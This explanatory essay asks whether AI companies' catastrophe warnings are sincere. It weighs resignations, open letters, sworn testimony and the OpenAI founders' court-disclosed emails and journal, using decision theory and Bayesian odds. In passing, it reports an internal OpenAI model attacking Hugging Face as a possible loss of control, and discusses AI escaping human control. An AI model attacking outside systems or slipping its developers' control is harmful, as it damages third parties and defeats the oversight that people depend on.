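# Staff departures, whistleblower letters and disclosed private messages as evidence of what AI developers believe

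## What insiders' behaviour can show about a developer's beliefs

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems publicly say that the technology could cause a catastrophe, and some of their staff say it could kill everyone. In September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, described the leading American models as dangerous and asked for regulation and independent tests before release. Such warnings revived a long-running argument over whether advanced AI could escape human control, which is the subject of ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

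A second argument is about whether AI companies mean what they say. Their public statements cannot settle this, because the sincerity of those statements is what is in dispute. Some of the other evidence comes from current and former staff: resignations, dismissals, open letters, sworn testimony, and private messages that courts or leakers later made public. This evidence can be very informative, but it needs more careful reading than it usually gets.

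### Sincere, exaggerated or toned down

President Donald Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, and the investor David Sacks, who co-chairs his council of science advisers, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), the companies stood to gain from their warnings both influence over the rules before the midterm elections and a reputation for caution as they prepared to sell shares to the public. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction draws attention away from current harms, such as military uses of AI. Anthropic replied that it had asked for regulation for several years, and OpenAI replied that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

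Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, answers that an honest warning can still sell the product, since a technology able to end civilisation should also be able to handle a customer's email. 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026) summarises a discussion of the same question among editors at the news site TechCrunch. Kirsten Korosec thought the warnings might be unintended boasts about capability, even where the fear was real. Sean O'Kane objected that some recent incidents, including an attack by an internal OpenAI model on the AI company Hugging Face, looked more like a loss of control than polished publicity.

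In much of this dispute, a warning's effect on sales is confused with the belief behind it. A company overstates the danger if it describes more danger in public than its people believe in privately, understates it if it describes less, and is sincere if the two roughly match. Whether a warning works as advertising is a separate question, because a sincere warning may raise the share price and an exaggerated one may frighten customers off.

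If a researcher resigns and writes that her colleagues privately expect disaster, her letter is evidence against the view that the developer overstates the danger in public, because it suggests that private fear is high. The letter doesn't show whether the developer's public statements are sincere or understate the danger, since private fear would be high in both cases. Distinguishing these requires evidence of a gap between private and public views, such as an internal estimate of the danger well above the published one.

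### Why a choice does not reveal a belief by itself

People often treat a resignation as proof of what the person leaving thinks, because they trust actions more than words. A belief inferred from choices that involve sacrifice or from private words, rather than from public statements, is called a revealed belief. Economists and philosophers have worked on how to infer beliefs from behaviour since Frank Ramsey proposed a method in 1926. The statistician Leonard Savage published the best-known version in 1954.

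The method rests on betting. Offer someone a prize if a coin lands heads, or the same prize if it lands tails. If she chooses heads, she presumably thinks heads likelier. Savage proved that when a person's preferences over a rich enough set of options obey certain axioms, they fix a single probability for each state of the world, and she ranks every option $f$ as if by its expected utility:

$$U(f)=\sum_i u(f(s_i))\,P(s_i)$$

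Here the $s_i$ are the possible states, $P(s_i)$ is the probability she assigns to each, and $u(f(s_i))$ is the value she places on the option's outcome in that state. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, the proof requires that a given outcome be worth the same to her in every state. The coin meets that condition because the prize is worth the same to her after heads or tails.

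Catastrophe severely violates the condition that money be worth the same to the bettor whichever outcome occurs. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines a political expert who expects a certain candidate to win and thinks his victory would ruin the country so completely that winnings would no longer matter to her. She has no reason to bet on the result she thinks most likely, so her bets mislead anyone who copies them. Baccelli also imagines a surgeon who thinks his wife has a one-in-three chance of dying in an operation. If her death would turn him against money, his bets imply that he thinks her death is less likely than an impossible event.

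Shares in an AI company pose the same difficulty. Suppose an employee gives probability $p$ to AI killing everyone before she could spend the money. She can keep shares that would otherwise be worth $V$ to her, or sell them now for $C$. Keeping is worth $(1-p)V$ and selling is worth $(1-p)C$, so the factor $(1-p)$ cancels, and she keeps them whenever $V$ exceeds $C$, whether $p$ is 1% or 60%. Holding on to the stock is therefore poor evidence that she does not believe the warnings. (The cancellation is not exact in real life. If she could spend the cash before the disaster, fear gives her a reason to sell.)

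Giving up shares differs from selling them because the employee gets no money in exchange. Coxon gave up equity to leave Anthropic, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. An employee who expects money to become worthless soon will think she is losing less than a colleague who expects to retire on it. Giving up equity is therefore some evidence of fear, but it is also easier for people who are already rich or who hate the job.

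The underlying trouble is general, and Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, states it exactly. Take any set of choices that fits a belief $\mu$ together with values $u_s$ for outcomes in each state $s$. The same choices fit any other belief $\tilde\mu$ that rules no state out, provided one rescales the values to

$$\tilde u_s=\frac{\mu(s)}{\tilde\mu(s)}\,u_s$$

However much of an insider's behaviour we observe, it can't separate how likely she thinks a catastrophe is from how much she would mind contributing to one. Suppose an employee resigns when $p \times w$ exceeds $c$, where $p$ is the probability she gives to a catastrophe, $w$ is how much she would mind having contributed to it, and $c$ is what leaving costs her, with $w$ and $c$ in dollars. One employee has $p$ at 50% and $w$ at 2 million, and another has $p$ at 1% and $w$ at 100 million. Each product is 1 million,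 so both resign if leaving costs them 900,000. Their resignations look identical, even though the first employee thinks a catastrophe is 50 times as likely as the second does.

People with similar beliefs also make opposite choices. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Coxon left, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger himself stayed at Anthropic.

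Savage recognised that inferring beliefs from choices is difficult because choices also depend on what people want. "The problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it," he wrote to the economist Robert Aumann. Economists who infer wants from choices face the reverse problem. Revealed preference theory, which began with Paul Samuelson in 1938, holds in its strongest form that a preference is only a pattern in what someone chooses. The standard objection is that choices also depend on beliefs. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) repeats the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she believes it is avocado. It would be wrong to conclude from her choice that she likes wasabi. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, wants economists to abandon the notion of revealed preference. Its recent defenders reply that economists mostly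 have only choices to work with, and that leaving out psychology keeps their theories general. Beck answers that a safer inference is worth little if it cannot explain why people chose as they did. This matters for resignations because the purpose of studying them is to explain why people left.

So the observer must either learn the wants from somewhere else or find a question on which they make no difference. Tsakas takes the second route. A man lies paralysed, and an observer wants his wife's probability that he will recover. Money would mean more to her if he did, so her bets on recovery mislead. Now let him join a drug trial, with an even chance of drug or placebo, and keep her ignorant of which he got. Once his recovery is settled either way, she does not care which it was. Bets that pay only if he recovers therefore show her true probability, $a$, that a recovered husband had the drug.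 Bets that pay only if he stays paralysed show the matching probability, $b$. Since the overall chance of the drug is one half, her probability of recovery $r$ must satisfy $ar+b(1-r)=\tfrac12$, which gives

$$r=\frac{\tfrac12-b}{a-b}$$

With invented values of 0.6 for $a$ and 0.45 for $b$, $r$ is one third.

Nobody leaving a job works through such a set of bets, but the method suggests looking for remarks and choices on side questions where the person has no stake in the answer. Baccelli concludes more broadly that any complete solution needs information about preferences that goes beyond choices. In practice, much of that information comes from what people say or write. Their public statements are in dispute, so private ones, such as the emails that OpenAI's founders exchanged from 2015 on, matter so much in this argument.

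### How far one letter should move a reader

An observer who cannot read a belief off an action can still ask how much better one account predicts the action than another does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the rule in a form that suits two rival hypotheses. Write $S$ for sincerity, $O$ for overstatement and $E$ for the evidence:

$$\frac{P(S\mid E)}{P(O\mid E)}=\frac{P(S)}{P(O)}\times\frac{P(E\mid S)}{P(E\mid O)}$$

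The left side is the odds after the evidence, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that a company is sincere, a 40% chance that it is overstating and a 20% chance that it is understating. A researcher then resigns with a public letter about her colleagues' private fears. The reader judges that such a letter had a 60% chance of appearing within the year if the company was sincere or understating, and a 20% chance if it was overstating. The likelihood ratio of sincerity to overstatement is therefore 3, and the odds between them move from even to 3 to 1. If the reader instead thinks the letter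 had a 50% chance of appearing if the company was overstating, the ratio is only 1.2, and the letter barely changes the odds.

| Hypothesis | Before the letter | After, if exaggerating companies seldom produce such letters (20%) | After, if they often do (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstatement | 40% | 18% | 36% |
| Sincere statement | 40% | 55% | 43% |
| Understatement | 20% | 27% | 21% |

Sincerity remains twice as likely as understatement in every column, apart from rounding. The probability of understatement rises in the third column only because overstatement became less likely.

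A large staff can by itself bring the ratio close to 1. Suppose a company has 2,000 staff, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing such a letter in a given year if the company overstates, and a 3 in 1,000 chance if it is sincere. For any one person the ratio is 3. But the chance that at least one person writes a letter is 86% in the first case and 99.8% in the second, a ratio of about 1.15. The existence of a letter is then very weak evidence, and the number of letters is much stronger evidence. On these numbers a sincere company should produce about six letters a year, so a year with exactly one would favour overstatement by roughly eighteen to one, unless contracts, shares or fear kept other writers silent. If one letter encouraged the author of another, the two are not independent evidence, and a reader cannot multiply their ratios as if they were.

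The same arithmetic applies to the companies' own warnings. If Serazio is right that doomsday talk helps to sell AI, executives have a reason to talk that way whether or not they believe it. The likelihood ratio of a public warning therefore falls towards 1, which makes the warning weak evidence of sincerity. It would be evidence of insincerity only if executives who didn't believe such warnings were more likely to give them than those who did, and critics who infer insincerity from the commercial benefit alone have not shown this.

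### Whose belief, and belief in what

"Anthropic believes" or "OpenAI believes" can refer to one employee, to the executives who decide what to build, or to the company as an actor with budgets, filings and official positions. Their beliefs can differ. In an example Jennifer Lackey gave on an Oxford University Press blog (2014), every board member of a lightly fictionalised tobacco company accepts that smoking is addictive and causes cancer. Because of the money at stake, the board agrees that the company's position will be that smoking is not addictive and does not cause cancer.

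Philosophers disagree about what such a company believes. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Epistemology of Groups* contrasts two views. On the first, a group believes something when, for example, most of its members do. On the second, the joint-acceptance view, a group believes whatever its members agree to accept together. The second view implies that the tobacco company believes its own denial and therefore is not lying, which is hard to accept. Yet Lackey's *Group Belief* describes a widespread opinion that members' beliefs are neither necessary nor sufficient for the group's belief. For AI developers, it is safer to name the believer each time. A researcher's resignation is direct evidence about the researcher. It is evidence about the executives only through what the researcher saw and heard of them, and it reveals very little about the company's official position.

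Believing that a danger exists is also different from giving it priority. An executive may put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and carry on because she expects rivals to build the same system less carefully, wants the money, or thinks the benefits justify the risk. Coxon was describing priorities when he told Mills that pressure to race forces companies to cut corners, and beliefs when he said that the builders think AI could kill everyone. Evidence of one is easily mistaken for evidence of the other, but a company that skimps on safety may still believe the danger is real.

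Finally, a sincere belief can be mistaken. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. According to 凤凰网, TechCrunch's Anthony Ha remarked that this is a personal probability with no calculation behind it that anyone could check. Ha nonetheless distinguished Coxon from the executives because Coxon had sacrificed his job for his judgement.

### Kinds of insider evidence

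Two useful ways to sort this material are by what the source lost by providing it, as Ha's remark suggests, and by the audience the source had in mind.

| Kind of evidence | Cost to the source | Intended audience |
|---|---|---|
| Resignation with a public explanation | Salary, unvested shares, perhaps future jobs | The public and former colleagues |
| Quiet resignation | Salary and unvested shares | The employer |
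| Disputed dismissal | Heavy, though the employee did not choose it | The public, once each side gives its account |
| Open letter from staff | Standing at work; less for anonymous signers | The public and lawmakers |
| Sworn testimony or a complaint to a regulator | Legal fees, and punishment for lying | A court or officials |
| Public agreement from someone who stays | Some goodwill from managers | The public and colleagues |
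| Private email or diary | None at the time; embarrassment if it comes out | One reader, or nobody |
| Internal memo | Little | Staff, and perhaps whoever they might leak it to |

An employee who leaves may lose unvested shares, which the company has promised but the employee does not yet own. A leaver may also have signed a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of the former employer, and could be sued for speaking out. These possible losses and risks matter because they deter some people who would otherwise make the statement without believing it. Lawyers apply a related idea to statements against interest, which harm the speaker's own finances, position or legal standing.

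People usually sacrifice nothing by sending a private message, and its value as evidence comes from whom it was written for. Many private messages become public through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant documents, and most of the people who wrote them didn't expect that. They had no customers or regulators to impress, and less reason for preference falsification (misstating one's views because of social or career pressure). Private messages can also expose understatement better than resignations can, because a reader can compare a private estimate with a public one from the same date. But writers still have reasons to shape what they tell a recipient. A founder writing to a wealthy backer wants funds, and a manager writing to a nervous team wants to calm it. Someone writing a memo to several thousand employees probably assumes that a journalist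 will read it within the week.

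## The OpenAI founders' private emails and journal

Many private messages about OpenAI's early years are public because Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued the others. Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 with others including Sam Altman, now its chief executive, Greg Brockman, now its president, and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. Musk left the board in February 2018. The earliest emails date from 2015, seven years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the founders can't have written them to sell it.

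### How the documents became public

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding aims. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's lawyers replied that he was a jilted backer who wanted to help xAI, the rival developer he had started in 2023. In March the company published some of his old emails. Musk took the case to federal court that August, and in November 2024 emails from 2015 to 2019 were made public in court papers. Musk or one of his aides had sent or received every message, so he could get them without waiting for discovery. OpenAI (2024) answered in December with its own selection, arranged to show that Musk, too, had wanted a for-profit company.

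Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's journal in discovery. Outsiders learned of it only in January 2026, when the lawyers revealed that they had hundreds of pages, according to Cohen's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*. That month, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted the journal in an order refusing OpenAI's request to decide the case without a trial (FindLaw, *Elon MUSK, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Samuel ALTMAN, et al., Defendants*). OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) later included longer extracts. By then thousands of pages of evidence were public, and Heath (2026) drew on them in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

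Fortune (2026) reported that Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, leaving two of the 26 claims in his November 2024 complaint. Those two were breach of charitable trust (roughly, misusing money given for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment. For three weeks in April and May 2026, jurors in Oakland heard from the founders, from former directors who had removed Altman in 2023, and from Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff.

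On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted their advisory verdict as her own and dismissed the claims (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The time limit was three years (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jurors answered only the questions about timing on their verdict form (The Decoder, 2026), and nobody decided the merits. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal.

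The verdict therefore does not show whether the founders broke a promise, let alone whether they feared AI. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers had declined to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit because Musk had not shown that he was likely to win, Fortune (2025) reported. But ten months later she thought the evidence was good enough for a jury to hear.

### Safety, openness and DeepMind, 2015 and 2016

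On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible "to stop humanity from developing AI". Since AI was probably coming anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology and researchers would receive start-up-style pay. In June he added that safety "should be a first-class requirement". In November he proposed bylaws requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

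Gonzalez Rogers relied on some of these emails when she wrote that "the founders feared AI's unconstrained potential". She treated this as undisputed, but neither side had much reason to dispute it. Musk's case depended on the others having betrayed a noble founding purpose, and OpenAI still tells the public that it exists to benefit humanity.

The emails support a narrower conclusion. Musk was already well known for fearing AI, and Altman wanted his backing, so Altman had reason to open with a line about stopping AI whatever he felt himself. He didn't name a danger in that first message. The proposed bylaw is better evidence of his beliefs, because it would have limited what he could release later.

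The founders' emails about openness are more revealing. The new lab had promised to try to share its technology freely, and its founders were praising open AI in interviews. On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded them an email from a critic, whose name is blacked out in the court papers, arguing that publishing AI freely could increase the danger. Sutskever conceded a good deal of this. He wrote that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, openness would help "someone unscrupulous" with a lot of hardware. He said OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to succeeding, though sharing everything was right for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup."

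This is hard to read as marketing, because Sutskever was writing to three colleagues who had already committed themselves, and the danger he described counted against the openness that was helping them hire. The exchange also comes closer than anything else in the emails to showing that the founders understated their concerns in public, since they were more worried about openness in private than their interviews suggested. But any such gap soon narrowed. In March 2016 Brockman proposed telling a fact-checker at *Wired* magazine that it might be better not to share "a potentially dangerous technology" immediately. His draft left out the part about recruitment, and Musk approved the wording.

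In 2016 Musk worried mostly about DeepMind, the Google-owned AI lab led by Demis Hassabis. In February he guessed that its chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Two days later, when Brockman asked him how much to pay new recruits, Musk told him to offer more and wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He added that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

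Musk was afraid of a rival's artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work), which is different from being afraid of AGI itself. Someone who fears that AGI will escape anybody's control has a reason to want every developer to slow down, including his own, while someone who fears who will own it has a reason to build it first. Musk's emails about DeepMind fit the second fear, but they also fit an ordinary wish to beat Google. If nobody could stop AI, as Altman claimed, even someone with the first fear may prefer to have AGI in his own hands, a conclusion that is very convenient for anyone who wants to build it.

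### The "AGI dictatorship" email and the break with Musk

By mid-2017 the founders had decided they needed far more money for computing. That July Sutskever told Musk that within about four years an overnight experiment might carry "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", and that AGI might need less than $10 billion of hardware. He was asking for capital, which tends to encourage exciting forecasts.

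A passing remark Sutskever made in September is stronger evidence of what he believed. On a call about what kind of company to form, he suggested that the mission could be to "minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI", according to the notes that OpenAI published. "Ex risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. Nobody on the call was arguing about whether the danger existed, and Sutskever had little to gain by bringing it up.

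Musk wanted a majority of the shares, the post of chief executive and initial control of the board. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent him and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that they shared his fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and that it was therefore foolish to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself.

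They had doubts about Altman as well, writing that they could not fully trust his judgement and that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" they asked him. They admitted that they had let the prospect of financial return in two or three years drive their own decisions. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* treated these suspicions as the main news in the 2024 batch of emails.

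Sutskever and Brockman said they had kept quiet until then because they were afraid of losing their partners. Nine minutes later Musk replied that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay. He had been giving about $5 million a quarter. Because their email put that money at risk, it is much better evidence of what they believed than an email flattering a donor would be.

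It is mainly evidence that the two men thought AGI might really arrive and would make its owner enormously powerful. They mentioned AI safety only in passing, and said nothing about machines turning on their makers. They also had a personal stake in the argument, because more control for Musk meant less for them. They told him they would happily give up equity and personal control to work with him, but Brockman's journal from around the same time makes that hard to take at face value.

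On 31 January 2018, Brockman made the plainest statement that AGI itself could kill people. Musk had just written that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and Brockman replied with a long plan that included the line "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." Brockman wanted real work on controlling AI, having heard Musk call such work at other institutions a "fig leaf", and said that OpenAI must not risk destroying the world in a close race.

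However, Brockman was trying to keep a donor who was close to leaving. He put these points under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called "our biggest tool". He also told Musk that only OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. He could have sincerely believed all of this, but a fundraiser would also have reason to describe a mortal danger and present his team as the only one able to prevent it.

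Another message from that April avoids this problem. Shivon Zilis, who advised Musk and acted as his link to OpenAI, sent him a list of updates from a conversation with Altman. One was that OpenAI's program for playing the video game Dota 2 was improving so fast that some staff worried AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought. The item was not a pitch to Musk, who had left the board by then, but it reached him third-hand, from the staff through Altman and Zilis.

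### What Brockman wrote for himself

Brockman has kept a journal since 2010 to think through decisions. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him at the trial what audience he wrote it for, he answered "Myself", Cohen reports. The journal therefore avoids the main weakness of the emails, each of which was partly an attempt to persuade somebody. Even text messages can be less spontaneous than they look. In October 2022, when Musk complained about OpenAI's valuation, Altman had Zilis look over his reply before he sent it. In it, he pointed out that the board could cancel everyone's equity "if needed for safety".

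In the best-known journal entry, Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Gonzalez Rogers dated the entry to September 2017, while Local News Matters reported that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo presented it as being from August. In the passage she quoted, Brockman also called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and worried that Musk's terms would ruin "the economics".

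On 6 November he wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. He wrote that they couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also wrote that taking the nonprofit from Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Some days later he added that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

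At the trial Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, and Molo asked why he hadn't given most of it to the nonprofit, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The entries are very good evidence that Brockman wanted to be rich. But dreaming of a billion dollars doesn't rule out expecting a catastrophe, for the same reason that holding on to shares is weak evidence of what an employee fears. Brockman was comparing two ways to set up a company, and a fortune from either would be worthless if AI killed everyone. The entries do show that he cared about money as well as the mission, and that money was prominent in his thinking during the talks with Musk.

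Brockman's notes contain a similar inference about Musk. After a conversation with Zilis, he wrote that Musk wasn't going to risk his own money or give up on Mars. If Musk "really thinks that AGI is gonna happen first" and change everything, he wrote, "then why not?" It isn't clear whether the thought was Brockman's or Zilis's. As with similar inferences, Musk's refusal to pay doesn't establish what he believed. He may have doubted that AGI was near, but he may also have cared more about Mars, for which he said he needed $80 billion, or have thought that OpenAI would lose to Google however much he gave.

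The journal also offers a rare check on the emails. In September 2017 Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever would like to continue with the nonprofit structure, and in January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit. Between those two messages, at least in November, Brockman privately preferred a for-profit company. OpenAI maintains that this preference was not kept secret from Musk and that nobody lied to him. Still, Brockman sounded keener on the nonprofit in his email to Musk than in his journal. He may have slanted some of what he told Musk about danger in the same way, so "if everyone dies" should be discounted a little. Sutskever's reply about openness and his aside about existential risk need less discounting, because neither was part of an appeal to Musk for money.

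### Which pages the two sides showed

Each side chose extracts to support its argument. Musk's lawyers quoted the November line about wanting the b-corp. OpenAI accused him of cherry-picking and printed more of the entry, in which Sutskever says he "can be made happy in the non-profit world". Brockman's list of options also puts a well-funded nonprofit second. OpenAI's version also omits part of the middle of the entry, marking the gap only with dots in brackets.

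Careless quotation can reverse the meaning of a line. The Next Web reported that Brockman had called his public commitment to the nonprofit "a lie", although he had written that it would become one if they switched within three months. At the trial, Molo asked Brockman about texts or emails on removing Musk from the board, then accused him of inventing the idea afterwards. OpenAI's lawyer responded by reading "real decision is fire Elon" from the same journal entry Molo had been using. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live, called Molo's questioning misleading.

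Court documents allow this sort of correction, whereas usually only the leaker picks the extracts from a leaked memo. But the two sides can correct each other only on matters in dispute, which here were a charity and money. When Musk's lawyers asked what the AI researcher Stuart Russell could discuss as a witness, the judge answered that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial. So lawyers went through hundreds of pages of Brockman's journal looking for promises and mentions of money. The entries they made public contain little about catastrophe, but we would expect roughly that however much Brockman worried about it, so it is very weak evidence of what he believed. The emails may be skewed in the opposite direction, because both sides had a use for messages in which the founders sounded devoted to humanity.

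OpenAI centred its defence on Musk's position as a competitor. The defendants called him "a frustrated commercial competitor", New India Abroad reported, and OpenAI described the lawsuit as harassment meant to help xAI. Musk had asked for any damages, up to $134 billion, to go to OpenAI's charitable arm. But he also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and restore OpenAI's nonprofit status, which would have badly damaged xAI's strongest rival. xAI was also suing OpenAI over trade secrets. A judge threw that case out, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, and xAI appealed in July 2026.

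Musk's interest is a good reason to distrust his choice of extracts and his interpretation of them. But it doesn't change what Altman wrote to him in 2015, and OpenAI has published many of the same emails itself. OpenAI has interests too. AP put its value at $852 billion at the time of the verdict, when a share sale was expected. OpenAI published its founders' doubts about Altman in full in December 2024, but this is weak evidence of candor because court papers had already made them public a month earlier.

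### Old fears and present ones

The emails show OpenAI's founders discussing dangerous AI among themselves in 2015 and 2016, when they had nothing to sell to customers, and some of that discussion was awkward for their own plans. In OpenAI's case, this is strong evidence against the critics' simplest theory, that AI companies invented the danger to advertise their products. The emails are much more consistent with a subtler theory, that the founders used fear of a bad AGI to promote their mission. They needed to attract donors, and researchers whom Google could pay more, and the fear helped with both groups. The founders could have felt it and used it at the same time, and Brockman's letter of January 2018 reads that way.

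The emails and journal don't establish what OpenAI's leaders believe now. Of the four founders in these exchanges, only Altman and Brockman are still at the company. The three years in which Brockman expected to solve safety in broad strokes ended in January 2021, and the published journal entries don't show how he reacted because they date from 2017. He stopped writing about OpenAI in the journal in 2023. Altman told the jury that he and the others had started OpenAI partly because "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". That matches what Sutskever and Brockman wrote in 2017, but Altman was testifying as a defendant about what he had thought eleven years earlier.

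## The removal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

Sutskever and Brockman told Altman in 2017 that they could not fully trust his judgement, and then worked with him for six more years. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed him as chief executive, with Sutskever among those who voted him out, and he returned to the job five days later. The people who removed Altman have since explained their decision, several of them under oath, and their explanations are mostly about whether he told the truth. A popular theory at the time was that the directors had seen something frightening in OpenAI's research. That would make the dismissal much stronger insider evidence than a researcher's letter, because directors could look across the whole company and they risked its survival by removing him.

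### From dismissal to return

In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company. The three outside members were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that on 16 November Sutskever and the three outside members signed a document dismissing Altman and making Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

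The next day Altman joined a video call from a Las Vegas hotel, and Sutskever gave him the news. Altman asked how he could help, according to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, as retold in 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026). The board also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that three senior researchers left the same day, including Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating the risks of AI.

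Over the weekend investors pressed the board to reverse its decision, and Murati tried to rehire Altman. On Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch. Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, offered to employ Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who joined them. On Monday 20 November almost the entire staff, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept. The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday night, and by Wednesday the 22nd Altman was set to return. D'Angelo kept his seat on the board, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost theirs. Bret Taylor joined as chair, along with the economist Larry Summers.

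### The board's public reasons

On the first day, the board's only explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job. Its published statement (OpenAI, 2023) gave no example of anything he had said or withheld. In a second statement on the Sunday, which Field quotes, the directors said his "behavior and lack of transparency" had left them unable to supervise the company properly. They also called their decision to remove him the only way to defend OpenAI's mission, which is to make sure that AGI benefits everyone.

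Neither statement mentions a dangerous model, which is weak evidence that the directors weren't worried about one. Announcing that your own company is building something dangerous frightens customers and invites lawsuits, so the directors had a reason to speak only vaguely about candour whatever they feared. On the other hand, the three outside directors owned no shares in OpenAI, and nobody has shown that they stood to make money by removing Altman.

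### Sutskever's memo and testimony

Sutskever has given the most detailed account. Lawyers questioned him under oath for up to seven hours in a pre-trial deposition on 1 October 2025, and he testified before the jury on 11 May 2026. He had left OpenAI in 2024 to start a rival, Safe Superintelligence. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he still had a financial interest in OpenAI that had risen in value, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Testimony that hurt Altman might therefore help Safe Superintelligence but reduce the value of his stake in OpenAI.

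Before the dismissal, Sutskever had discussed Altman with D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, who asked him for screenshots to support his claims. He sent them a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. When later asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever replied "Termination." He sent the memo using a form of disappearing email because he feared leaks, and he kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to shut the discussions down. He also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

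The memo was private and risky to send, but Sutskever wrote it to get Altman fired, so it is closer to advocacy than Brockman's journal is. Much of it was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo said that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also didn't speak to several other people whom the memo named as able to confirm its stories, because, he said, "it didn't occur to me."

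One item directly concerned AI safety. It was an accusation that Altman had lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior lawyer at OpenAI, thought about the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed new models before release. Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo (an updated version of GPT-4), had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to, though at the time he had believed that he knew. He said that no new facts had changed his view since then, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

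OpenAI's lawyer picked these passages to make the memo look careless, and she largely succeeded, but she was not trying to give a fair sample of its 52 pages. In April 2026, *The New Yorker* reported that a dossier of about 70 pages accused Altman of misrepresenting facts to executives and directors, particularly about safety.

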